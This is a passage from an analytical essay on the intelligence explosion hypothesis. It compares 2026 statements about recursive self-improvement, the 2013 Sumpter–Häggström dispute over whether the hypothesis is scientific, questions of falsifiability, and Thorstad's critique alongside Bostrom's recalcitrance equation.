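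The dispute between Chollet and Barak depends less on definitions. Part of it may well disappear if neither can use the words "accelerating" and "explosion", because they are talking about different things. Chollet compares the importance of discoveries in two periods, while Barak describes how results feed into new tools. But two of their other claims are in tension, and neither uses those words. Barak says that simulating a population of average humans, with more people and at greater speed, would speed up scientific discovery. Chollet says that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in the design of AI.

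Chan and colleagues give some support to Barak's side by arguing that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers, or if they worked a tenth as fast. That seems right, but it doesn't show that ten times more researchers would produce an equally dramatic gain. If a laboratory already has as many people as its computers can keep busy, losing most of them would slow its progress much more than adding others would speed it up.

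### The statements of September 2026

In September 2026 several prominent people made statements that seem to conflict. Early that month Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower development. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was "starting to happen" across the industry.

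A few days later, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton spoke to reporters after briefing members of the US Congress. According to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026), which relies on an NBC News report, he said that AI "is designing better AI" and called this recursive self-improvement. Hinton is also a co-author of the paper by Chan and colleagues, which appeared later that month, with Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They write that the productivity gains from automating AI research "have not yet reached the threshold" for an intelligence explosion, although newer systems are probably approaching it.

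Hinton's statement to reporters doesn't contradict his paper with Chan. He told reporters that AI systems do some of the work of designing better ones, whereas the paper defines an intelligence explosion as a dramatic acceleration in which advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. A loop in which systems help design their successors can exist without producing that acceleration, as Intel's did.

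The term "recursive self-improvement" causes more trouble, because Anthropic has used it in two ways. In June 2026, the company applied it to AI systems that design, build and train their own successors without humans driving each step, and said this had not yet happened (Fortune, 2026). Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also presents it as still to come. By September, Amodei was writing that recursive self-improvement had started. The facts may have changed over the summer, but his later statements suggest that the meaning had changed too. On 30 November, he said that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding, but might be able to in the near future, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

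Here are the statements with the disputed terms removed.

| Statement | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Anthropic in June, as reported by Fortune | AI systems do not yet design, build and train their successors without humans driving each step |
| Amodei in September | AI's growing ability to build AI is the main reason why progress has sped up since the summer |
| Hinton in September, as reported by NDTV Profit | AI systems now design better AI systems |
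| Chan and colleagues in September | AI's help has not yet raised productivity enough to set off a compression of years of progress into months |
| Amodei in November, as reported by The Straits Times | AI systems cannot yet build their successors without human intervention and understanding |

All five can be true together, so much of the apparent conflict is about wording. Some writers also seem to disagree because they describe the same facts in different tones. In August, Forethought listed AI systems that write code for new AI systems and run experiments to improve them, and counted these as "minor examples" of partial automation. Hinton's phrase for the same activities sounds far more dramatic.

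But there may be a real disagreement about speed. Amodei says that progress became drastically faster in the summer of 2026, while Chan and colleagues describe the progress of the last few years as rapid but "largely steady". They may not have meant to include the most recent months, but if they did, the two claims conflict however "explosion" is defined, and measuring the rate of progress before and after the summer could show which is right. In November the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. At that rate a year's progress takes a little over six months, a large gain but well short of years of progress in months.

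Amodei has since begun to mark the stronger sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for legislation with speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement (RSI). The adjective works like one of Chalmers's subscripts, so Amodei can say that the partial kind has started and the full kind has not. Other writers use the term without an adjective for the strong sense. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), written in December, describes a race towards recursive self-improvement and what follows "once RSI takes off". A reader who knows only Amodei's September essay could think that he and Häggström disagree about whether RSI has begun.

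### When a redefinition is legitimate

People can still have good reasons to redefine words. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with an exact one, a process he called explication. He thought such a replacement could be more or less satisfactory, but not true or false, and he gave four criteria for judging it. The new concept should be similar enough to the old one to take its place in most cases, and its rules of use should be exact. It should also be fruitful, which for an empirical concept means that it helps people state many general laws, and as simple as the other three criteria allow.

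Carnap allowed a new definition to differ somewhat from a word's everyday meaning. The everyday word "fish" once included whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes them. They accepted the difference because animals in the narrower group have much more in common, so zoologists can make more general statements about them. Carnap also described how "warm" gave way to "warmer" and then to temperature, which lets scientists state laws that "warm" is too crude to express.

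Infinite growth is an exact and simple definition, but it fails on similarity because it excludes nearly everything that proponents predict. It is also hardly fruitful as a concept of machine intelligence if no real machine can fall under it. The definition of superintelligence that admits calculators is too broad. It groups them with dogs and chess programs, and we learn almost nothing from it about what they have in common. Shalizi's usage is harder to dismiss, because von Neumann's remark about a singularity concerned technology and human affairs in general, and the industrial revolution is fairly similar to what he had in mind. But Shalizi's usage is a poor replacement for Good's concept, which is about machines.

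The definition in Chan and colleagues stays close to Good's idea and concerns a rate that people could measure, but it isn't very exact. "Years into months" could mean two years in eleven months or ten years in one, which are speed-ups of about 2 and 120 times. The AI Impacts survey's threshold, a tenfold speed-up within five years, is more exact. Nothing special has to happen at exactly tenfold, but people who agree on how to measure the speed-up can agree on whether the world has reached that threshold.

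The wide concept that Chollet, Naam and Vinding use can also be fruitful. If science, companies, economies and AI research are all classed as self-improving systems, researchers can describe them with dA/dt = kA^r and compare their values of r. But Carnap's criteria do not justify applying the value found for one system to another. Even if r was below 1 for Intel, researchers would still have to estimate it for automated AI research.

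Exact definitions matter most when people write rules, as the term "full" recursive self-improvement shows. Suppose that AI systems do all the research for each new model in a month and a person then spends one day approving it. A strict reader could say that full recursive self-improvement never occurs because a human intervenes, yet the approval lengthens each cycle by only about 3 per cent. Machines could also build their successors with no human help while each gain was smaller than the last, and nothing like an explosion would follow. Autonomy and acceleration are separate properties, so a law written to cover one might not cover the other.

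Anthropic has adopted a measure stated in days, which avoids part of this problem. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI. If each new model must help build the next, the cycle could then run at most 26 times a year, or at most four to six times with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends. Häggström considers 14 days absurdly short. If six more generations follow once the process takes off, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waiting periods add up to 84 days. He and Amodei can argue about whether that is enough without first agreeing on what counts as full recursive self-improvement, although somebody still has to decide which models advance the frontier.

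## The view that the hypothesis is not yet science

An exact definition would let people recognise an intelligence explosion once it had started, but it wouldn't tell them beforehand whether to expect one. Some scientists think nobody has enough data to say anything useful about that. On this view the hypothesis may turn out to be true, but it isn't science yet. David Sumpter, a professor of applied mathematics at Uppsala University, argued along these lines in October 2013, in a guest post on Olle Häggström's blog. Häggström had invited him because readers often complained that he himself took wild scenarios about the future too seriously. Häggström replied the next day, and they continued the argument in the comments.

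### The chariot in Mesopotamia

In *Why "intelligence explosion" and many other futurist arguments are nonsense*, Sumpter (2013) finds nothing logically wrong with the arguments he has read. He calls them nonsense because they have no connection with sense data, meaning anything anyone has observed.

He asks the reader to imagine living in Mesopotamia 5,000 years ago and seeing a wheeled chariot for the first time. You might predict that some magical power will replace the horses, that tracks will cover the planet and carry people at 20 times running speed, and that flying chariots will drop bombs that can destroy whole cities. Your neighbours call this nonsense and tell you to get on with the harvest. So you build a four-wheeled waggon to carry the crops, and this advances science.

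The long forecast came more or less true, but Sumpter thinks the neighbours were right to reject it, because the sight of a chariot was not enough to support it. He uses Bayes' theorem, a rule for calculating how probable a claim is given some data. He says that, given the data, the four-wheeled waggon was so much more probable than the engines and bombs that the neighbours could call the forecast of engines and bombs nonsense.

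Sumpter has a good point about detail. Suppose the neighbours gave engines one chance in ten, and gave the tracks, the speed, the flight and the bombs one chance in ten each, assuming everything before them had happened. The whole forecast then has one chance in 100,000, while the prediction that something other than an animal will one day pull a vehicle still has one in ten. His argument therefore counts most against detailed forecasts. The comparison with the waggon is weaker, because M1 and M2 are compatible. Both came true, so a high probability for M2 doesn't make M1 improbable.

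Sumpter's modern counterparts of the waggon include a robot that can walk for two minutes in a small gust of wind without falling. Researchers can make a prediction about such a robot, test it, revise their model and try again. Sumpter thinks every science depends on this loop, and that models alone can't answer remote questions on which there are no data. He doesn't mind if people discuss such questions for fun, as they might visit a tarot reader.

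### The comparison with climate science

Häggström (2013), in *No nonsense*, says Sumpter's post makes two claims: that an intelligence explosion is not a scientific topic, and that it is very unlikely to happen. Neither implies the other. Häggström says he is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and only wants to show that Sumpter's argument fails.

He accepts the loop as a fair test of what counts as science but thinks work on the intelligence explosion can pass it. He says researchers in this area use data, including the exponential growth of hardware performance known as Moore's law, the fact that nature has produced intelligent life at least once, and research on biases in human thinking. He grants that none of these alone implies an explosion.

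Häggström then considers the hypothesis that an explosion is likely to happen around 2100. Nobody could test this directly in 2013, but the same was true of forecasts of the climate in 2100, which climate scientists deduce from models of things they can observe, such as the greenhouse effect, the carbon cycle and the feedback from water vapour. His other example is the hypothesis that a newborn baby would not survive thirty minutes in a tank of fuming nitric acid. As far as he knows, nobody has tested this, yet chemistry and physiology leave no real doubt about it.

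The comparison shows that a claim can be scientific even if nobody can test it today, but not that the intelligence explosion had already met that standard. A deduction needs tested links between its parts, as well as tested parts. Climate scientists can use physics to work out how extra carbon dioxide affects the temperature, but nothing comparable connects Moore's law or the evolution of the brain with an explosion. That would require knowing how much a gain in machine intelligence improves the design of the next machine, which Häggström himself names as a key part of the problem. He also concedes that climate forecasts stand on "incomparably firmer ground".

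Häggström used the comparison again in his book *Here Be Dragons*. Debunking Denialism's *Harbingers of Doom* (2016), a hostile review in several parts, goes through his data one by one. The reviewer argues that the existence of intelligent life is as compatible with machines that improve slowly over centuries as with an intelligence explosion, and that the existence of rats is no evidence that two-tonne rats are possible. The reviewer adds that research on biases might suggest that believers in an explosion are biased themselves. In another part of the series, the reviewer points out that chip companies have used Moore's law as a target, so the trend is partly a self-fulfilling prophecy.

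These are reasonable objections to the strength of the evidence, but they don't show that the hypothesis is untestable. The reviewer even gives an argument against that conclusion. We may not live to check a claim that a comet will be visible only in 2120, but Debunking Denialism counts the claim as falsifiable because some observations would refute it. A forecast that gives a date for an intelligence explosion is falsifiable for the same reason.

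Häggström answers the claim about probability with an example from running, which shows that a much harder task can be almost as probable as an easy one. He had finished the Gothenburg half marathon in all 16 of his attempts, and he put his chance of finishing the next one at about 0.97 and his chance of completing its first 500 metres at about 0.995. The whole race is 42 times as long as those 500 metres, but if finishing it had also been 42 times less likely, his chance would have been only about 0.02.

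### How both positions shifted

In the comments under Häggström's post, Sumpter said he had never meant that an explosion was very unlikely, only that he didn't know. He said he could predict how a runner would do because he had a model that people had tested on many runners. He had no such model of an intelligence explosion and didn't know where to start. He could build models by extrapolating Moore's law, studying developments in bioengineering, or looking at programs that play *Jeopardy!*, but each model would contain many quantities that nobody could estimate. Some models would predict an explosion and others would not.

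This is a better argument than the one about the chariot, because it doesn't require the probability to be low. Another commenter, Anders M., meant to criticise Sumpter but reached nearly the same position. He imagined someone in 1919 who saw the engineer Robert Goddard struggle to make a rocket fly straight for ten metres and concluded that a trip to the Moon was extremely improbable. People reached the Moon fifty years later, one step at a time. Anders M. thought nobody in 1919 could have known whether the trip was probable.

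A commenter named Emil objected that physical limits stop runaway growth in every other field. Häggström agreed that limits exist and called the idea of limitless growth a straw man. Emil then asked why the limits should come only after machines had become far more capable than people. Häggström replied, correctly, that this was an open problem. But that also means nobody had the evidence to rule out an early limit.

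Sumpter first said that he and Häggström agreed on whether the topic was scientific. He placed hypotheses on a spectrum according to how much data supported them, and called those below some threshold "nonsense". He had in mind someone deciding which research to fund. Häggström welcomed this as a retreat from the guest post, in which Sumpter had written that such speculation had nothing to do with serious scientific discourse. Häggström added that climate research already received at least 1,000 times as much money as research on the intelligence explosion, so a little money for the latter might make sense. Sumpter replied that the probability of a model tends to fall exponentially as data become scarcer, which makes 1,000 a small number. He gave no argument for this and went on to call the intelligence explosion "still nonsense and (at present) unscientific".

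The words "at present" leave room for better data to change the verdict. Häggström had written that his climate comparison was enough to rebut Sumpter, but he also conceded that it was up to him to show that relevant data existed, and he described research on the subject as still very poor compared with established sciences. He asked whether Sumpter wanted data that could inform a theory or data that would conclusively prove an explosion possible and likely. He said there were no data of the second kind, which was why the question remained open.

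Sumpter thought the theorists had not collected enough data to inform a theory before they started. Charles Darwin sailed round the world for five years and talked to farmers about breeding before he sketched his tree of life. Sumpter invited readers to compare how much of *On the Origin of Species* is about data with how much of an article on the intelligence explosion is about data. He didn't accept a shortage of data as an excuse, because neurobiologists, geneticists and researchers on learning algorithms had produced vast amounts that bear on intelligence.

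Häggström finally suggested that he and Sumpter disagreed about how much deduction is acceptable relative to observation. He was willing to accept more deduction than Sumpter because the question was so important and he saw no other way to make progress for the time being. One commenter, AlphaCeph, pointed out that in most fields waiting for data before theorising about a technology does no harm, but that waiting could be disastrous if the first machine that surpasses humans is hard to control. This is a good reason to start work early, but it doesn't make any conclusion about an explosion more probable.

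Chalmers's method for verbal disputes would bar both men from saying "nonsense" or "scientific". Without those words, they agree that an explosion is possible, that the data are thin and that nobody can yet give a reliable probability. They still have a factual disagreement about whether theoretical work can achieve much before better data arrive. Researchers have since gathered measurements that neither man had in 2013.

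### Predictions without a date

Some versions of the hypothesis would remain untestable however much data people collected. The philosopher Karl Popper, who made falsifiability a criterion of science, used swans to explain why. One black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white. But no number of white swans refutes the claim that at least one non-white swan exists, although a single black one confirms it. "An intelligence explosion will happen some day" is like the second claim. An explosion would confirm it, but if none has happened by the year 3000, a believer can go on waiting. "No intelligence explosion will ever happen" has the opposite problem, because one explosion would refute it but no amount of waiting could confirm it.

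Häggström (2017) complains that people exploit this asymmetry to put the whole burden of proof on their opponents, and he coined the word "vulgopopperian" for them. His example concerns superintelligence rather than the explosion itself. One hypothesis is that superintelligence is too hard for human technology to achieve by 2100, and the other is that it is within reach by then if progress continues unhampered. His Gothenburg colleagues Shalom Lappin and Devdatt Dubhashi argued in effect that the first hypothesis should stand until someone builds a superintelligent machine. Häggström replies that somebody with the opposite preference could equally insist on the second until someone finds a provable obstacle, and he thinks both demands are arbitrary.

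Dubhashi compared the risk from superintelligence to the fear that the particle collider at CERN might create a black hole and destroy the world. But physicists had given strong arguments that such a disaster was unlikely, and Häggström knows of no comparable arguments about AI. He is right that someone who says "it won't happen" needs evidence as much as someone who says "it will". Someone who says only "we can't tell", which is roughly the position Sumpter reached, needs much less evidence.

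The date in Häggström's two hypotheses removes most of the asymmetry, because once it has passed, people can check whether superintelligence has arrived. But if there is no superintelligence by 2100, his phrase "if progress continues unhampered" would let a defender say that a war or a regulation got in the way, much as a defender of Chalmers's argument can appeal to a defeater.

A threshold makes it clear what would count as an explosion, but it doesn't make an undated claim refutable. "Some day technology will progress ten times faster than now" is precise enough, but however long people waited without seeing it happen, it could still come true later.

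| Addition | Rewritten claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A date | Before 2100, AI will make technology progress at least ten times faster than it did in 2013 | The year 2100 arrives and progress has never been that fast |
| A threshold for every step | From now on, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before, until capability has risen a thousandfold | One doubling takes at least as long as the one before |
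| A condition | If AI systems do all AI research for two years without human help, AI will progress at least ten times faster by the end of those years | AI systems do all the research for two years, and progress is less than ten times as fast |

The threshold in the second row needs no calendar date because each doubling sets a deadline for the next. If the last doubling took eight months, the claim fails once eight months pass without another. Few proponents would accept such a strict version, since one bad year would refute it, but they could allow for that by averaging over several doublings. The conditional claim is the closest to Good's, with a time limit that he didn't give, but nobody can test it unless the condition is met. All three claims need an agreed measure of progress or capability.

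Adding a date can't make a claim more probable, because "before 2100" rules out more than "some day" does. This makes Sumpter's two demands hard to meet together. He wants testable predictions but also objects that detailed forecasts are improbable, and more detail usually makes a forecast easier to test. The world-population forecast of 1960, for example, was specific enough to be proved wrong.

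Proponents have published claims of these kinds, though they usually hedge them. In *Intelligence Explosion*, Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) defend the dated claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100. They also defend the conditional claim that, if people create such AI, there is a good chance that an explosion will lead to vastly superhuman AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also makes a conditional claim, that AI able to meaningfully substitute for human research labour would "probably" compress decades of progress into years or months.

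A single outcome cannot refute a claim hedged with a word like "probably", but it can still count against it. Suppose one forecaster gives an explosion before 2100 a probability of 90 per cent and another gives it 10 per cent. If none occurs, the evidence favours the second forecaster by nine to one, because the second gave that outcome a 90 per cent chance and the first gave it only 10. Nobody can calculate this ratio without stated probabilities. Häggström's own hypothesis, "likely to happen around 2100", gives neither a precise probability nor a precise date.

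Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, recommend extracting a falsifiable version from vague claims about AI, if necessary against the wishes of the person who made them. For example, when someone predicts an "Omega point" in 2040, readers have to work out what would and wouldn't count as one. Armstrong and colleagues warn against choosing a version that is easy to ridicule or defend. They add that the extracted claim is often weaker than the original seemed. For instance, one writer argued that no intelligence can outperform every other in all circumstances, which sounds like a proof that AI is impossible but still allows a machine to beat every human in every situation a human will ever meet.

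Dated predictions don't help much if the dates keep moving. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, made between 1950 and 2012, and found that over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Each of these forecasts could fail, but a field that always expects success in about twenty years has in effect made an undated prediction. The researchers also shared Sumpter's worry about the loop of hypothesis, prediction and testing, seeing little opportunity for it while the machine didn't exist and nobody had detailed plans for it. They advised connecting general predictions to evidence from the near future wherever possible, which would give Sumpter some of the data he wanted without requiring Häggström to stop theorising.

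### Whether more evidence would settle the matter

Sumpter objects that the evidence is missing so far. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025), of Georgetown University's government department, go further and doubt that evidence alone could end such disagreements. They ask why people disagree so deeply about whether AGI will transform society, which is a wider question than whether there will be an intelligence explosion. They study the two camps' writings and the history behind them, but report no new measurements.

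They call the camps transformationalists and skeptics. Strong transformationalists think the transformation is inevitable, while weak ones think it is only likely. Weak skeptics also make long-range forecasts but expect slower growth. Strong skeptics, such as the philosopher Margaret Boden, think long-range forecasts of technology are meaningless or a distraction from nearer problems. Sumpter's position in 2013 was close to Boden's.

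Fisher and Severini argue that everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions, and that the answers on offer are "not liable to scientific proof":

- Can technology produce an intelligence that isn't biological, and could we recognise it?
- How far ahead does it make sense to forecast technology?
- Will innovation speed up, keep a steady pace or stagnate?

They conclude that the debate is not simply about empirical facts, and that some of the questions behind it may never have full answers.

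Like Sumpter, Fisher and Severini find that people can fit very different forecasts to the same data. Theodore Modis supplied much of the data in Kurzweil's 2005 book, but he thinks it shows the middle of an S-curve that will level off, not the exponential growth Kurzweil sees. But Sumpter expects progress to come from more data, and he thought his own research on collective behaviour might one day contribute. Fisher and Severini want more philosophers, historians and political theorists in the debate. If they are right that the central questions have no scientific answers, the hypothesis is not on its way to becoming science, and Sumpter was too optimistic in writing "at present".

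Some of their own examples are evidence against this stronger conclusion. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected the share of people online to level off at around 72 per cent. Fisher and Severini report that the figure in the United States is now about 92 per cent and still rising, so this forecast was tested and failed. They also cite economists who estimate that research productivity halves about every 13 years, which bears directly on whether innovation will speed up. Neither result proves what will happen by 2100, but evidence can support or weaken a forecast without proving or disproving it, as it does in climate science.

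Fisher and Severini show more convincingly that expertise in AI is not enough to settle the debate. Asterisk's *A Field Guide to AI Safety* similarly notes that deep disagreements among safety researchers surprisingly often concern matters outside AI. Some of these matters are worldviews that would be hard to test, such as assumptions about human nature. Others are questions about how the economy will respond to weak AI systems or how easy it is to improve on bacteria. AI researchers have no special authority on these questions, but economists and biologists can make predictions about them and check the results.

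## The view that the hypothesis is substantive and poorly supported

Economists have measured how much harder research gets as a field matures. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses their figures to argue that defenders of the intelligence explosion have far too little evidence for it.

Thorstad wrote the paper partly because he disliked most of the earlier objections. Many critics had said that nobody can explain what "intelligence" means. In a 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he expresses some sympathy with this objection but denies that it removes the worry. Like Chalmers, he thinks the argument doesn't need the word. If machines' scores on a hundred IQ tests, exams and benchmarks rose faster and faster until they were far beyond any human's, being told that this isn't really intelligence wouldn't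 be very reassuring.

Thorstad therefore challenges the claim that machine intelligence will grow exponentially or hyperbolically until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours, rather than the concept itself. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply in *Rebooting the Singularity* that this standard is too demanding, but Thorstad regards their weaker version as a different claim. He doesn't say that such growth is physically impossible. His 2022 working paper called the growth assumptions "implausible", while the published version calls them "undersupported", which is milder because a claim can lack good evidence and still be true.

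### The burden of proof

Thorstad calls the hypothesis extraordinary, meaning that it has a low probability before we look at the evidence for it. Bostrom, one of its best-known defenders, gives a reason to agree. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he distinguishes a slow rise from human level to superintelligence, over decades or centuries, from a moderate one over months or years and a fast one over minutes, hours or days. He thinks a moderate or fast rise is more likely, but he grants that the base rate for so large a change at those speeds is zero, because the nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took at least decades.

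If a hypothesis starts with a low probability, ordinary evidence is not enough to make it likely. Someone who gives the hypothesis a probability of 1 per cent, and then finds evidence that is ten times as likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false, should raise that probability to only about 9 per cent. Reaching 50 per cent would take evidence that is about a hundred times as likely.

Whether the hypothesis is extraordinary is open to dispute. A commenter on *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, an online digest of the paper, cites work by David Roodman which suggests that the world economy has grown hyperbolically over the very long run. The commenter doesn't find it extraordinary that this trend would roughly continue, and would expect a large rise in intelligence to come with it. But world population once followed a similar curve and no longer does, so the precedent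 isn't very secure. I think Thorstad is right that defenders need to provide evidence, but how much they need depends on which historical trend we compare the future with.

### Ideas that get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting any fish back. The fish near the surface are easy to catch, and each later one takes longer. He gives figures from three fields:

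- In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty drugs approved by the US regulator. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one.
- Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries increased their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, but growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent. Each dollar therefore bought only about half as much growth.
- Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, according to the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. Chip makers kept up Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, only by putting in vastly more labour and money.

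One cause of this decline is that researchers have more and more existing knowledge to learn, and machines might cope with that better than people. But Thorstad argues that the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them. Even a small effect adds up over many cycles. In the earlier example of a thousandfold rise in 73 steps of 10 per cent, if each step takes 5 per cent more research than the one before, the last takes about 34 times as much as the first.

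But harder ideas slow growth only if the research effort fails to keep up. In the chip industry, it kept up for 43 years. In a self-improving loop, the machines would supply much of the effort, and more of it as they improved. The commenter on the *Summary* makes this objection, pointing out that progress can accelerate even when every doubling of intelligence is harder than the last.

Transistor counts doubled 21 or 22 times between 1971 and 2014, so an eighteen-fold rise in the effort needed means that each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. For a rough comparison, suppose AI research gets harder at the same pace. If doubling the capability of AI systems adds more than 14 per cent to the effective research effort, each doubling comes sooner than the last, and if it adds less, growth slows.

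Thorstad's figure covers only one side of this comparison. As he acknowledges in a footnote, diminishing productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research achieves, not how much research machines could do. To show that growth will slow, he would also need to estimate the latter.

### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad takes his argument about bottlenecks from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. An algorithm has many parts, such as search, computation and storage. The parts that engineers can't speed up limit the whole algorithm, just as the work people do limits a project in which only the tools get faster.

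He expects bottlenecks in both software and hardware. Computer scientists have long worked on search algorithms and neural networks, and some of these may already be near the best possible performance. Better hardware requires people or machines to mine materials, build factories and generate power, and he doubts that all of this could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. For research to go a thousand times faster, the steps that stay at their old speed can make up at most 0.1 per cent of the original time, which is less than nine hours in a project that used to take a year.

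This is a good argument against research that gets faster without limit. But Thorstad also says that a single bottleneck would halt an intelligence explosion, which doesn't follow. Suppose capability doubles every two years, and automation makes research ten times faster but never more than that. Capability then doubles every 2.4 months and rises a thousandfold in two years, provided that later doublings don't need more research than earlier ones. The growth is exponential rather than hyperbolic, but most people would still call it an explosion. Bottlenecks slow growth more when ideas also get harder to find, because research can't keep speeding up to compensate.

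Thorstad uses Moore's law again to illustrate physical limits. Packing more transistors into the same area means pushing more energy through the circuit, which can overheat it. A new chip factory costs billions of dollars. The transistors in the best circuits are about ten times as wide as an atom, and at that size quantum effects start to interfere. In 2024, he reported that many forecasters expected Moore's law to end within the decade and that most of the others thought it had already ended.

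Such limits show that growth must stop somewhere, but they may lie far above human level. Bostrom points out that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second. He thinks physics allows a mind to run at least a million times faster than a human brain. Thorstad's point about delay is stronger, because growth slows while engineers look for a way round each obstacle, even if they find one.

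### Intelligence and computing power

Thorstad argues that machine performance has risen much more slowly than computing power. He is replying to an inference people sometimes make, that machine intelligence must be growing exponentially because computing power is. To show that the pattern is not limited to chess, he cites a 2022 survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found the same straight-line improvement in Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil reservoir modelling.

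He also argues that if intelligence did rise in proportion to hardware, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent between 1972 and 2022, because the best chips went from 3,500 transistors to 114 billion. Thorstad expects many readers to find this implausible. Anyone who accepts it has to say what sort of intelligence has grown so much, and why further gains of that sort should make machines proportionately better at designing other machines.

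If intelligence instead lags behind computing power, exponential growth in intelligence requires super-exponential growth in computing power. According to Thorstad, research on scaling laws, which relate a neural network's errors to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, seems to support the same conclusion. The Elo ratings used for chess and Go are logarithmic, so these lines are straight partly because of the choice of scale. Thorstad accepts that other measures showing consistent exponential gains would count against him, and he invites anyone who distrusts his measures to offer some. He wrote in 2024 that nobody had done so.

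Thorstad's reasons are not fully independent. Moore's law appears in three of them, and he accepts that performance may lag behind computing power because later improvements are harder to find. If the growing difficulty of research explains the slow gains in chess, the two don't count as separate evidence against the hypothesis.

### Chalmers's single example

Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by contrasting Alan Turing with an average person. Thorstad objects that this is only one data point, while the thesis has to hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Few sceptics would deny that progress was once easy, and Turing worked at the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries or run into bottlenecks. The example therefore comes from the period most favourable to Chalmers.

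Thorstad adds that Chalmers conflates intelligence with the ability to design machines. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. Chalmers could answer, as he does elsewhere, that his argument needs only design ability. But then Turing's machines should have had impressive design ability, and it isn't clear that they had any. It also isn't clear that Turing's own design ability was only slightly above average, since his designs are good evidence that it was much higher.

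These objections leave the proportionality thesis without the evidence that Chalmers offered for it. They don't show that the thesis is false.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom writes the speed of an intelligence explosion as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by the quality of that effort. Recalcitrance is how much effort it takes to add one more unit of intelligence, and it can rise or fall. Bostrom gives the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where the corners and edges are easy, the middle is harder, and the last few pieces are easy again.

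No observation could refute this equation, because any rate of progress is consistent with some level of recalcitrance. If intelligence rises slowly despite great effort, recalcitrance was high. Bostrom says the equation is "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure its quantities. It becomes a prediction only when he adds an assumption about how recalcitrance changes.

In his best-known illustration, an AI system doubles in capability every 18 months while people do nearly all the work of improving it. It then reaches what he calls the crossover, the point beyond which its own work drives most of its improvement. Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to intelligence, so that a system twice as intelligent is half as hard to improve by one unit. If we call the system's intelligence at the crossover 1, the equation becomes:

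dI/dt = k(1 + I)I, with k = ln 2 / 18 per month

The 1 in the brackets represents the constant effort of people outside the system, and the I beside it represents the system's own effort, which equals theirs at the crossover. The final I comes from the falling recalcitrance.

We can solve the equation by tracking the ratio I/(1 + I), which grows exponentially at the rate k and so doubles every 18 months. The ratio starts at 1/2. It reaches 2/3, where I is 2, after about 7.5 months, and 1000/1001, where I is 1,000, after 17.97 months. About 19 hours later, at exactly 18 months, the ratio would reach 1. No finite I gives that ratio, so I becomes infinite in the model. Bostrom puts the thousandfold rise at 17.9 months, but the equation gives a rise of only about 260 times by then.

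We can see which assumption matters by keeping everything else the same and changing recalcitrance.

| Recalcitrance as intelligence rises | Equation | Time to double | Time to a thousandfold rise | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls in inverse proportion | dI/dt = k(1 + I)I | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months | Hyperbolic |
| Stays constant | dI/dt = k(1 + I) | 10.5 months | About 13.5 years | Exponential |
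| Rises in proportion | dI/dt = k(1 + I)/I | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years | Close to linear |

The rows differ by only a few months at the first doubling, but by a factor of more than a thousand at the end. Falling recalcitrance isn't enough by itself, because a thousandfold rise still takes about 15 years if the AI contributes no effort of its own. But the AI's own effort is what people mean by self-improvement, so the assumption about recalcitrance is the one that needs defending.

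Bostrom bases his assumption that recalcitrance falls on history. If constant effort had doubled capability every 18 months, each doubling would have added more than the last for the same effort, so recalcitrance would have fallen as he assumes. He thinks this is roughly in line with Moore's law combined with advances in software. Thorstad argues that intelligence hasn't doubled every time hardware has, and that the effort wasn't constant, since chip research rose eighteen-fold. Bostrom concedes in an endnote that the effort wasn't constant, but suggests that progress in software may make up the difference.

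Thorstad concludes that hardware recalcitrance has been rising, but I don't think this follows from the chip figures. They measure the effort needed for a doubling, while recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit. By 2014, a doubling added about three million times as many transistors as in 1971, for 18 times the effort, so the effort per added transistor had fallen by a factor of about 165,000. If transistor counts measured intelligence, Bostrom's model would still produce hyperbolic growth, with an exponent of about 1.8 instead of the 2 that follows from his own assumption.

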